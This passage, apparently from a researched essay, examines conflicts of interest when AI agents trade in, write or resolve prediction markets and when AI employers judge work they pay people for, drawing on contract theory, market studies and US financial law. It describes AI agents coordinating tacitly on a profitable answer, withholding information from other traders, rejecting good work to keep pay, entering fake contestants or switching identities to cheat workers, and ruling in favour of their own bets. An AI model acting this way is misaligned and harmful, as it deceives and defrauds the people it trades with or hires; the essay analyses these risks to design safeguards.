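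The theory requires the later participants to bring independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence of copies of one model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, traded on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones.

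If *N* forecasters have an error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth 1.4, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether it had five copies or 40, while one copy working alone scored 70%.

In the earlier example, a self-resolving market needed 21 later participants with clues that were right 80% of the time. If their errors were as correlated as these copies' errors, they would provide only as much information as 1.4 independent participants, and adding more copies would never make up the difference. This estimate is rough because the copies had no private information. Copies that each investigated different evidence would be more independent, though they might still misread it in the same way.

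Training seems to cause much of the correlation. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after a common stage of training that teaches them to give the answers people prefer. This training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The figures may be unusually high because the questions came from a test designed to catch popular misconceptions. The largest model was also far smaller than today's best.

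Mixing models helps only partly. Four models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.40 with one another. At that correlation, any number of models is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent forecasters. In Kota's test on Kalshi questions, the correlations between different models' errors were higher, at 0.53 to 0.69.

Shared errors also penalize better-informed participants. Suppose copies of a model all wrongly believe that a claim is 90% likely. A human who has checked the claim moves the forecast from 90% to 30%, and the next copy moves it back. If the reference participant is another copy, the human loses about 0.79 points and the second copy gains the same amount. The market rewards the copies for repeating a mistake and gives the human a reason to stop participating, even though no copy has lied or coordinated with another.

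Copies of a model could also coordinate deliberately without exchanging messages. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams expect honest trading because people have little in common except the question, but identical models share their training and often their instructions, so they could all choose a more profitable number. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports something similar in simulated asset markets, where agents running the same model adopted the same mistaken strategy, even when no price bubble formed. Their individual predictions still varied quite a lot, so the coordination was imperfect, and nothing suggests that they intended it.

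Earlier models may not have been able to carry out such a plan. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private clues that together revealed the answer to a question. In 99% of the markets, the agents told one another less than they wrote in their private notes. But they planned badly, often becoming more open in the third and sixth rounds of a nine-round market, as if it were about to end.

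The same experiment tested whether AI traders can work out what others know from their trades, as participants in a self-resolving market must. In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of nearly 1. The probability fell to 0.73 in a harder version and 0.50 in the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of what others knew about one another. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where their markets more often stayed near 0.5 instead of giving the wrong answer a high probability. Models released since then may do better.

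Galanis's markets and those of Begin and colleagues all settled on known answers, so they show how well AI traders combine information, but not whether the traders stay honest when the market pays them for agreeing with a later copy of themselves. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the same models the same questions and changing only how the markets settle.

### Paying for evidence instead

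Yiling Chen, one of the designers of the 2023 market, has since helped develop a market that settles on evidence. In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), traders submit evidence as well as forecasts. In the main example, they forecast which of two AI models is better at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes once it has collected a set number of questions. It then picks the winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly.

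If θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of questions that the two models got right, the first wins with probability

e^(θ₁/τ) / [e^(θ₁/τ) + e^(θ₂/τ)]

where τ controls how random the choice is. With scores of 60% and 50% and τ = 0.1, the better model wins 73% of the time.

Outsiders can inspect this design by reading the questions and running the models themselves. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader gains very little by withholding evidence. They leave fabricated evidence to an AI judge, whose rulings traders can dispute by putting up money.

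But a trader could also search for genuine questions that favor one side. Suppose a fifth of the questions come from an agent that picks only those the weaker model alone gets right. The better model then scores 48% and the weaker one 60%, and the better model's chance of winning falls from 73% to 23%. Raising τ to 1 would limit the damage, since the better model's chance would fall only from 52% to 47%, but even without an attack the market would then favor the better model only slightly more often than chance.

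The market's creator chooses how many questions the market needs before it closes. A creator that also trades can wait until the market is a few questions short and submit the rest itself.

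## AI employers that judge the work they pay for

An employer that offers $50 for good work has written a contract that pays the worker if the work is good enough. If the employer also judges the work, it resolves the contract, and it saves $50 if it rules against the worker. Human employers who pay discretionary bonuses have always been in this position, and since early 2026 so have AI agents that post paid tasks for people on websites.

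### RentAHuman

The best known of these sites, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for errands, photographs and other jobs that software can't do. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the platform counted more than 776,000 sign-ups by July. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found only 779 tasks there on May 31, and employers had already cancelled 404 of them. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

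According to the instructions RentAHuman publishes for AI agents, an agent can register with a name and an email address, without a human operator. The agent then sets the task, price and deadline, and when it hires a particular person, it also writes the completion criteria. In one example from the instructions, an agent offers $200 for ten product photos on a white background, each at least 3,000 pixels square.

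An agent with a standard account pays the $200 into escrow before the work starts, where neither party can withdraw it. If the agent does nothing, the worker receives the money two days after the deadline. The agent can instead open a dispute, which freezes the money until the site's staff decide who gets it. Agents with enterprise accounts pay only after confirming that the worker has finished, so there is presumably no deposit for the staff to freeze.

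Anyone can check the size of a photo, but other tasks leave more to the employer's judgment. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes an account named Bubo Dangerson that offered $90 for a robot body design. The listing specified dimensions and screw positions, but an employer could still find fault with a design that matched them all.

Workers often can't tell whether an AI is hiring them. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February, 99 came through channels meant for software, and the site labeled all 99 employers as human. Some may have been human, since people can use those channels too. By May, 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks had labels listing an agent or bot as the employer, but nobody had verified those labels.

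### Work without pay

One of the February study's two researchers applied for a task that offered payment for following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot before the employer had accepted the application or owed any money. The employer never accepted the application or paid. It is unclear from the study whether the employer was a person or an AI.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no record of a hired worker. Some of those employers may have taken work from applicants and then closed the listing. Others may have lost interest and picked the wrong status, or hired someone elsewhere. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing, but that was because they failed to find paid work, not because an employer refused to pay for work they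 had done. Payments weren't visible in either audit of the listings, so it isn't known how often AI employers refuse to pay for good work.

The site's rules sometimes make such refusals easy. For tasks that collect photos, videos or documents, an employer can have people upload their files without applying first, so it sees the finished work before accepting anyone. Workers may also give up things they can't take back. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of tasks asked for proof of the worker's identity and 24% required workers to use a personal account.

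### Rejections on Mechanical Turk

Human employers had similar powers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that offered small online tasks from 2005 until September 30, 2026. The employer approved or rejected each piece of work, and a rejection cancelled the payment. The site's *Participation Agreement* forbade rejections "without good cause", but Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. The employer also owned the work as soon as the worker had done it, so an employer could reject a hundred survey answers without explanation and still use them.

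Workers responded by rating employers on an outside website, Turkopticon. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov found in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020) that employers with good ratings attracted workers faster. Working for them also paid about 40% more per hour, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. An employer who cheated could therefore lose workers, as long as workers could see its ratings and afford to turn down its tasks.

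Some workers could not afford to be selective about jobs. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she turned to the site in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home. She relied on it as a full-time job and says she had no meaningful choice about the low pay.

Amazon Mechanical Turk automatically approved work that nobody had reviewed within 30 days, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). This protected workers from employers who forgot about them, but such a rule is less useful against an AI employer, which can review every submission within minutes and is unlikely to miss the deadline for a rejection.

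### When paying the bonus is worthwhile

Standard contract theory avoids the problem by assuming that pay can depend on a result both sides observe. The main example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) has a worker who chooses among three levels of effort, which cost him $0, $1 or $2 (the dollar signs are added here). The result is worth $0, $1 or $7 to the employer, and more effort makes the $7 result more likely. The best contract pays the worker $3 for a $7 result and nothing otherwise. He then chooses the highest level of effort, and the employer keeps $3.50 on average.

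Suppose instead that only the employer can see the result. It will never admit to a $7 result, because that would cost it $3. The worker expects this and makes no effort, so the employer earns nothing and would be better off if it could not lie.

An employer that needs workers again has a reason to be honest. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that workers can rely on a promised bonus only if the bonus is no larger than what the employer would lose by breaking its word. Suppose that the bonus is $50 and the employer gains $5 in each later period if the worker stays. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar received next period. If the worker leaves for good after being cheated, the employer loses

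5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ/(1 − δ).

If δ = 0.90, cheating saves the employer $50 and forfeits future gains worth $45, so the employer comes out $5 ahead by cheating. If δ = 0.95, the future gains are worth $95, so the employer does better by paying. Paying becomes the better choice once δ rises above about 0.91.

The discount factor δ must also include the chance that the relationship continues. A patient agent that values next period's dollar at 99 cents would lose $495 by cheating. If there is also a 10% chance each period that its owner shuts it down, δ falls to 0.891 and the loss shrinks to about $41.

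Gossip among workers can deter an employer from cheating one of them, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to cheat them all at once. Suppose the employer has ten workers, each worth $5 a period, and all of them leave if it cheats one. With δ = 0.90, cheating one worker would save $50 and cost the employer $450, so it won't do that. Cheating all ten in the same period would save $500 for the same $450 loss, leaving the employer $50 ahead.

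### Honest mistakes

A worker who leaves after every rejection will leave some honest employers, because even honest employers sometimes misjudge work. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which 25 AI agents hired one another. The employer had to pay half the agreed price and decided how much of the rest to pay after inspecting the work. Employers underpaid 14% of the work that an objective test rated as adequate. They were especially bad at judging mediocre work, but they also kept any money they withheld, so the experiment can't show whether they underpaid by mistake or to keep the money.

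Mistakes weaken an employer's reason to be honest. Suppose an employer with δ = 0.95 wrongly rejects 14% of good work and loses the worker each time. Its future gains are worth 5δ/(1 − 0.86δ), or about $26, instead of $95. That is less than the $50 bonus, so the employer now does better by deliberately refusing to pay it. If workers forgave occasional rejections, the employer could occasionally cheat without losing them.

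*Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) concludes that pay should vary less when no outsider can verify the quality of the work. If the worker has no independent idea of how well he did, the best contract withholds the bonus only for the worst work. This makes disputes rarer but gives the worker little reason to do better than passable work.

Guaranteeing half the bonus, as in the simulation, is another compromise. The employer can then save only $25 by cheating, so it pays the rest even with δ = 0.90. But the worker also gains only $25 by doing good work, so he won't do the job well if that costs him $30 of effort.

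In the simulation, agents that had paid more fully as employers tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.44. This is weak evidence that honesty is profitable, since some models may have been better at both trading and judging work. The agents also had to keep their payment records, whereas an AI employer on an open website may be able to discard its own.

### Starting again under a new name

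An employer that cheats and reopens under a new name loses only the business it would have done while finding new workers. If that takes four periods, an employer with δ = 0.95 loses about $18 and saves $50. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if finding new workers takes at least 15 periods.

Agents can easily change names on RentAHuman, whose software lets them create identities, switch between them and delete them permanently. Each identity uses cryptographic keys, which prevent one agent from impersonating another, but an agent can have several identities. One account posted 20 listings under three names, including "Claude". Workers are also easy to replace, since the typical listing in February drew 29 applications.

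Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, makes a similar argument about AI agents that work for people. Future rewards can motivate an agent only if the same agent will be there to receive them, so Su treats replacing the agent as a discount factor of zero. An AI employer that uses a disposable name to hire someone for a single task is close to that case, however patient the employer is.

### A prize that someone must win

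An employer that keeps the money when it judges work to be bad has a reason to reject good work. It could instead hand over the $50 in advance and have it go to a charity if it judges the work bad. It would then save nothing by giving a false verdict, but its honest mistakes would sometimes send a good worker's pay to the charity.

*Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets* (Malcomson, 1984) describes a less wasteful solution, in which the money goes to another worker. A firm commits to promoting a fixed share of its staff to better-paid jobs. A court can check whether the firm kept this commitment by counting the promotions, even though it can't tell who worked hardest.

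For gig work, an AI employer could hire two people and promise a $100 prize to whoever does better. It pays $100 whichever worker it picks, so it can't save money by lying about their work. A smart contract could hold the prize and make sure one of the two receives it.

The prize has drawbacks even if both contestants are real. The loser of an online contest may have worked for nothing, whereas an employee who loses a contest at a firm still earns a regular wage. The two workers could also agree to do as little as possible and split the prize. And if one worker secretly promises to return $40 of the prize, the employer could save money by lying about whose work was better.

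### The fake worker

The arrangement fails completely if the employer can enter its own contest. Suppose an AI agent opens a worker account under another name, competes against two real people and awards itself the $100. The agent gets its money back and keeps the two people's work for free.

Each loser can believe that someone else did better, so this is a safe deviation, like a seller's invented bid. Even if the two people compare what they were told, they will learn only that the third contestant won. A long losing streak isn't conclusive either, because someone who wins one honest contest in ten will lose 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

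The agent may need to show work from its fake contestant, which it could produce by reading a real submission and altering it. Contestants could prevent this by sealing their entries until everyone has submitted one. Publishing the entries afterward would let the losers judge the winner's work, but it could also expose the addresses, faces and account names that workers sent as proof.

The platform's most direct defense is to check that every contestant is a separate person with no connection to the employer. On RentAHuman, workers can earn identity badges, but an agent could pay someone to lend it an identity. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that offered $12 to $15 for opening an email and phone account and $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. If a verified worker account also cost $150, an agent would recover the cost by awarding itself two $100 prizes.

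### Escrow with an independent judge

Escrow prevents an employer from simply keeping the money, but someone still has to decide when to release it. Upwork, an established freelance site, holds a client's deposit during fixed-price jobs and allows either side to seek help with a dispute. The rules of the three sites differ most when the employer objects to the work:

| Site | If the employer does nothing | If the employer rejects the work |
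|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Worker is paid after 30 days | Amazon doesn't resolve the dispute |
| RentAHuman, standard account | Worker is paid after the deadline | Staff review a dispute |
| Upwork, fixed-price job | Worker is paid after 14 days | Worker can file a dispute |

KlawWorker, a small service for AI employers, lets workers ask its staff for a final ruling when an agent rejects their submission. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such rulings on the Ethereum blockchain. The employer locks up the payment, the worker submits the work, and only a designated evaluator can declare the job complete. The worker gains nothing from this if the employer also runs the evaluator's account.

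A human who approves an agent's payments may not be independent either. On the hiring service OpenTrain, an agent can't release money until a signed-in person confirms the payment, according to the service's *Human Approvals (Co-Sign)*. That person is presumably the agent's owner, who also saves money when the agent rejects good work.

Even a fallible judge can deter cheating if workers appeal. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time and the losing side pays a fee. If an employer rejects good work and the worker appeals, the employer has a 10% chance of keeping the $50 payment, worth $5 on average, and a 90% chance of paying the fee. Any fee above about $5.60 makes cheating unprofitable. But if only half of workers appeal, the employer saves $27.50 on average before fees, and the fee has to exceed about $61. A fee that high would deter workers who can't afford to lose an appeal because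 the judge made a mistake.

The judge also has to be able to examine the work. An AI judge could examine a design or a translation easily and cheaply, though with the weaknesses described earlier. A phone call is harder to check. In one group of RentAHuman listings, an automated system hired people to call organizations, including a public library, and report what they learned. To check a report, the judge might have to make the call again, which would cost about as much as the original task.

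### Paying for time

An employer that pays by the hour gains nothing by calling the work bad. It can decline to hire the worker again, but it owes the same amount for the hours already worked. About one in seven of the February listings on RentAHuman offered hourly pay.

The worker then has less reason to try hard. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a worker who receives the same pay for every result chooses the option that takes no effort. The prospect of more work may motivate him, but not if the agent needs him only once or he expects the agent to disappear.

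An employer can also lie about how long someone worked, and a worker can stretch a one-hour job to two. A neutral record of the hours would help, but it may require tracking the worker's location or screen. Releasing the pay from escrow every hour limits how much a dishonest employer can withhold. At $25 an hour, a worker who stops as soon as a payment fails to arrive loses at most $25, however long the job is.

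Hourly pay therefore suits the phone calls better than the design of the robot body. An independent judge can check a finished design against its specifications, but would struggle to tell whether a caller who learned nothing had asked the right questions. The phone company's records would at least show how long the calls lasted.

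## Laws against betting on a contract one controls

People and firms profited from their own decisions long before AI employers judged the work they paid for. Some laws forbid the person who makes a decision from having a stake in it. Others allow the stake but punish fraud, so someone has to prove that the decision was dishonest, which is hard if an honest person might have made the same one. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules with humans and companies in mind.

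### Abacus and Rule 192

In early 2007 the hedge fund Paulson & Co. wanted to bet that American homeowners would default on their mortgages. It paid Goldman Sachs about $15 million to arrange a deal called Abacus 2007-AC1, whose value depended on 90 mortgage bonds. The investors in Abacus were in effect insuring those bonds, and Paulson took the other side by buying credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults.

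Paulson also helped choose the bonds. Goldman told investors that an independent firm, ACA Management, had selected them, and mentioned neither Paulson's part nor its bet. Nine months after the deal closed, rating agencies had downgraded 99% of the bonds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Goldman in 2010, alleging that investors had lost over $1 billion and that Paulson had made about as much. Goldman paid $550 million to settle and conceded that its marketing materials were incomplete.

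Homeowners' defaults decided the outcome, so nobody had to lie about it. The problem was that a trader had helped write the contract. The SEC's case rested on Goldman's failure to tell investors this, and it would have been far weaker if Goldman had told them.

Congress responded in 2010 by banning the bet itself. According to an SEC fact sheet, the Dodd-Frank Act prohibits participants in certain securitizations from making trades that involve a material conflict of interest, and requires the agency to write the detailed rules. *Statement on the Final Rule* (Uyeda, 2023) describes the aim as stopping those who help make the securities from profiting when they fail. The SEC proposed a first draft in 2011 but didn't adopt it after critics complained that it was unclear which trades the draft banned. The agency adopted Rule 192 in November 2023, and firms have had to comply since June 9, 2025,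 according to Alston & Bird (2024).

The rule applies to asset-backed securities, which pay investors out of a pool of loans or similar assets, and to synthetic versions such as Abacus. It covers the firms that sponsor, underwrite or place these securities, along with any affiliates that coordinate with those firms or see information about the deal before it closes. From the time a firm agrees to take part until one year after the first sale closes, it may not short the security, buy a credit default swap on it or make an equivalent trade if a reasonable investor would consider the trade important. The ban applies even if the firm tells investors about the bet, and the SEC doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to cheat anyone.

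The rule makes exceptions for hedging, market-making and commitments to keep a security easy to trade. For example, a bank that keeps $20 million of a security it created may buy $20 million of protection, because that only offsets its own potential loss. If it buys $100 million, it stands to gain if the security fails, and the extra $80 million is the kind of bet the rule is meant to stop. A market maker may temporarily hold a short position if it regularly buys and sells for customers and doesn't hold more than they are likely to want soon. SEC (2023) guidance also excludes trades that hedge only general interest-rate or currency risk.

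SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce complained of "lingering ambiguities and over-breadth" in the rule after more than a decade of work, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Prohibits "Securitization Participants" with Conflicts of Interest Engaging in ABS Transactions*.

The SEC's rule may be too narrow in one respect. The proposed version covered anyone who in fact directed the choice of assets, but the final version covers outsiders only if they have a contractual right to direct it. A hedge fund that only suggests bonds, as Paulson did, might therefore escape the rule, although the bank would not.

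A similar rule for prediction markets would bar a contract's writer from holding unequal numbers of YES and NO shares. An investigator could enforce it from trading records alone, without deciding whether the contract's terms were fair. For a resolver, the ban would have to last until the ruling was final.

### Firms that rule on their own swaps

A credit default swap also needs a resolver, because it isn't always obvious whether a borrower has defaulted. Since 2009, regional committees of banks and investment firms have decided whether a default has occurred. A full committee has 15 votes, ten for dealers and five for investors. Members often hold swaps on the borrower and are still allowed to vote.

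The committee warns the market in its rules that members may have a stake. It publishes how each firm voted but not what each firm held. A ruling on whether a default has occurred needs 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15. If the members can't reach that, the question can go to three outside experts.

Greece's debt crisis tested the arrangement in March 2012. On March 1, the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece had not yet triggered the swaps on its debt. On March 9, after Greece forced losses on bondholders who had refused a voluntary exchange, the committee ruled unanimously that it had triggered them. Sellers of protection paid out about $2.5 billion.

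The argument for letting these firms vote is that those who trade a product understand it best, which is similar to Scout's defense of UMA voters who bet. But the committees have better safeguards. Members are named firms with much other business to lose, and dealers often hold opposing positions. Four firms with the same bet can block a ruling, but the dispute then goes to outsiders, whereas UMA sends it back to the same token holders. The committees' weak point is that positions stay private, so an outsider can see that a bank voted for a default but can't check whether it tends to vote in favor of its own position.

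### Banks that set the rate they were paid on

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, gave banks more direct control. Each day, a panel of banks estimated the interest rate at which they could borrow from one another. An administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Payments on trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives depended on the result, and the panel banks held many of those derivatives.

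With 16 banks, eight estimates remained after the trimming. If one bank changed its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stayed among the middle eight, the average moved by 0.005 points. On $100 billion of three-month contracts, that was worth $1.25 million. Traders at several banks asked colleagues in writing to make such changes. Barclays settled first, paying about $450 million to US and British authorities in June 2012, and penalties for all the banks came to roughly $9 billion.

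Criminal cases against individuals were less successful. In January 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black. Prosecutors had shown that traders influenced the bank's estimates to help their own positions. But the banks were answering a hypothetical question, and prosecutors hadn't shown that the estimates were false because they hadn't proved that Deutsche Bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it named. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. The trial judges had told juries that an estimate influenced by a trading position could not be genuine, when they should have let the juries decide whether it was.

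A resolver who decides an ambiguous case for the money is hard to prosecute for making a false statement, because an honest resolver could have made the same ruling. Rule 192 avoids this difficulty because it depends only on whether the firm held the position.

Regulators punished banks for submitting false estimates of their borrowing costs to LIBOR, and eventually replaced the survey with rates based on transactions. SOFR, the main US successor to LIBOR, is calculated from actual overnight loans, typically more than $1 trillion of them a day. A trader can still try to move such a rate, but only by lending or borrowing at an unfavorable rate.

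### What US law requires of an exchange

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets under the Commodity Exchange Act. An exchange open to the public must register and follow a list of core principles. These require it to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", watch trading for abuse, limit positions where necessary, and minimize conflicts of interest in its own decisions. The exchange ordinarily certifies for itself that a new contract complies and can list it the next business day.

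In March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how these duties should work for prediction markets, including whether an exchange should add up a trader's positions across similar contracts when it applies a limit. The question matters for outcome control because one act can decide many contracts. A trader limited to 500 shares in each of ten contracts on the same product launch could gain as much from delaying it as someone with 5,000 shares in a single contract.

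Traders must also follow Regulation 180.1, which forbids fraud and manipulative schemes, whether intentional or reckless. A separate ban on manipulating prices requires proof that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price.

Neither rule clearly covers someone who openly makes an event happen. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which people bet on which words Coinbase's managers would use on an earnings call. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3". He called it trolling, and with a fortune of about $10 billion he didn't need the money from a $50,000 market. If he had first bet that those words would be used, he would not have lied, because he did say them. US derivatives law also doesn't generally require traders to reveal what they know or plan,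 unless they owe someone a duty to do so. A prosecutor would need to show that he had deceived someone or misused information that belonged to his company.

Recent criminal cases concern inside information. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes charges against Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier accused of betting on Polymarket about the raid that captured Venezuela's president. He pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 prosecutors also charged a Google employee with using inside information about searches to make more than $1 million on Polymarket.

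An exchange's own rules can be stricter than the law. Kalshi forbids candidates to trade on their own races and has suspended three congressional candidates for doing so. It didn't need to show that any of them had thrown a race or misled another trader. According to Law360's *'FBoy Island' Star-Turned-Va. Candidate Sues Over Kalshi Fine*, one banned candidate has sued, saying he wanted to draw attention to how prediction markets make money from candidates.

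### Kalshi as writer, resolver and owner of a trader

Kalshi writes and resolves the contracts on its exchange. Its parent company has also owned a separate company, Kalshi Trading, a market maker that offers to buy and sell those contracts.

Kalshi's staff have discretion in how they resolve contracts. The criteria for a contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars called for a figure from a major news source. The New York Times published a preliminary number within minutes of the show, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi settled on the first number, though it could reasonably have waited.

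CFTC rules require an exchange to forbid its employees from trading on it, so the person who made that decision could not legally have bet on the contract. This is the closest US law comes to a Rule 192 for resolvers. But the ban applies only to employees, so an affiliated company may trade. The safeguards between the resolver and Kalshi Trading are the general duty to minimize conflicts, the separation of the two companies and a promise of equal treatment.

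Under the standard fee formula that Kalshi used in 2025, a trade at 50 cents brought in 1.75 cents a share, or $1,750 on 100,000 shares, whichever side won. By comparison, if an affiliate held 100,000 YES shares, a YES ruling would be worth $100,000 to the group. An exchange would be foolish to risk its reputation and license for that amount, but customers reading a disputed ruling can't see the affiliate's position, so they have to trust the barriers between the exchange and the affiliate.

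Lawsuits have focused on the trading. In November 2025 customers sued Kalshi in federal court in New York, alleging that it ran illegal sports betting and that its market maker made them bet against the house without knowing it. Utah made a similar argument in October 2026, when it sued five Kalshi companies and two firms from Susquehanna, an outside trading group, and described the market makers as the house (Tupikova, 2026, *Utah Sues Kalshi and Susquehanna Over Prediction Market Bets*).

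Kalshi answers that customers trade with one another, that every exchange needs market makers, and that its affiliate competes with outside firms and gets no preferential treatment. This is a fair reply to the complaint that customers are betting against a house, since a market maker that quotes both sides can lose money on any contract and customers can refuse its price. But the reply doesn't address what would happen if a company related to the resolver held a large position on a contract whose outcome was ambiguous. Kalshi could address this by publishing its affiliate's position whenever it rules on a disputed contract, or by sending such disputes to an outside judge.

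Kalshi's enforcement staff mainly look for customers with inside knowledge. They opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. They search social media and employment records for links between a bettor and an event, and match customers' names against lists of paid campaign workers. These methods rely on the customer's personal history, and an AI agent that trades through its operator's account has no employer to look up.

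### Rulemaking up to December 2026

In 2024 the CFTC had proposed to ban whole categories of event contracts. It spent 2026 replacing that plan:

| Date in 2026 | What the CFTC did |
|---|---|
| February 4 | Withdrew the 2024 proposal |
| June 10 | Proposed to review sensitive contracts one by one |
| October | Published two rules on which bets count as swaps, and so fall under federal derivatives law |
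| November 23 | Finalized rules for reporting data on event contracts |
| December 3 | Proposed limits on advertising and other protections for retail customers |
| December 4 | Finalized the case-by-case review |

The CFTC's final rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal acts takes effect 60 days after its official publication, according to Gayed (2026) in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. A contract falls into one of these categories only if an event in that activity determines how it settles, and even then the CFTC must judge whether the contract is against the public interest.

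The rule therefore deals mostly with a contract's subject, and little with who writes, resolves or trades it. A contract on next month's AI releases would normally fall outside all five categories, even if its resolver had bet on it, and only the exchange's general duties would apply. The June proposal came closer to addressing control over outcomes. According to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), it favored sports contracts that settle on aggregate results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions. Contracts of the second kind are easier to manipulate because a single player can, for example, miss a free throw on purpose.

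The data rule may do more to expose conflicts. It requires exchanges to collect information on traders' identities, and the new reporting starts on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Regulators could use these records to link accounts that belong to one operator, if the operator opened them under its own name.

Which governments may regulate these markets is also unsettled. *CFTC Sues Arkansas to Halt Its State Court Case on Kalshi* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the CFTC sued in November 2026 to stop the state's consumer protection case against Kalshi, arguing that federal law takes precedence. On October 1, ReadWrite's *Prediction Markets Under Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reported that petitions on prediction markets had reached the Supreme Court and that there was an inquiry in the House of Representatives. If the CFTC wins, customers who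 think a contract was resolved dishonestly will depend more heavily on that one federal agency.

Several members of Congress want stricter rules. In January 2026, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to stop federal officials from trading on contracts about government decisions when they have inside information. In March, Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill that would ban contracts on government actions and on events whose outcome someone already knows or controls. The broader bill could exclude many useful questions, as could the strict listing rule that Chen and colleagues favor. Neither bill is aimed at resolvers who trade.

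### When an AI agent makes the trade

The Commodity Exchange Act applies to persons, which it defines to include individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. An AI agent is none of these, so a regulator has to pursue whoever built, runs or profits from it. Those people may not escape liability by calling the operation autonomous. In 2023 a federal court held that Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by the votes of anonymous token holders, was an association and therefore a person, and fined it about $640,000.

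Intent is harder to prove, but automated trading has produced some useful precedents. Michael Coscia, convicted in 2015 of placing orders he meant to cancel, had asked a programmer for software that would act "like a decoy", and the programmer's testimony helped prove his intent. Writing a tool that someone else misuses is usually not enough to convict a developer. Jitesh Thakkar, who wrote software for another trader accused of the same offense, went on trial in 2019. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

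An AI agent might write a contract, buy 1,000 YES shares and then rule YES in an ambiguous case. If its operator told it to favor its own bets, the instruction is evidence of intent, much as in Coscia's case. An operator who only told it to make money, but let it both trade and resolve, might still be reckless, especially if the operator had already seen it favor its own bets. An operator who forbade the conduct and checked for it would be hard to convict of fraud, although the traders on the other side would have lost just as much.

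The agent's notes could help investigators, since many agents write out their reasoning. Three AI agents on Manifold, for example, left a detailed plan for collecting bonuses. But even with notes showing what the agent was doing, a court would still have to decide whether to treat the agent's purpose as its operator's. The Act makes employers responsible for what their agents do at work, but Congress had human agents in mind.

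A prosecutor would also have to show deception, and the best candidate is the failure to tell traders that the resolver had bet. Advertising impartial rulings while the operator's agent holds shares is misleading, even if each ruling is defensible. A fraud case would probably fail if the contract's writer disclosed in it that the resolver would trade, as Terminator2 did on Manifold.

Rules that don't depend on intent suit AI agents better. Registered firms must diligently supervise the people and agents who handle trading accounts, and a regulator can punish poor supervision without proving that anyone planned a fraud. Someone running an agent at home usually isn't registered, so has no such duty. A ban on holding a position in a contract while resolving it would apply to both registered firms and home operators. A regulator would need to show only that the agent held the shares and that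 the operator owned the account.

### What remains uncovered

Nobody can exchange Manifold's mana for dollars, so derivatives law almost certainly doesn't apply to bets made with it. Consumer protection law might apply if the site misled people who bought mana, but a creator's decision to resolve a market in their own favor is a matter for Manifold's moderators.

US authorities can enforce the law against offshore platforms and their users to some extent. In January 2022 Polymarket paid the CFTC $1.4 million for running an unregistered exchange and agreed to block US customers, and the cases against the soldier and the Google employee show that prosecutors will charge people in the United States over bets made on the platform. It is much harder to act against an anonymous UMA voter who lives abroad, or against an agent whose operator nobody can identify.

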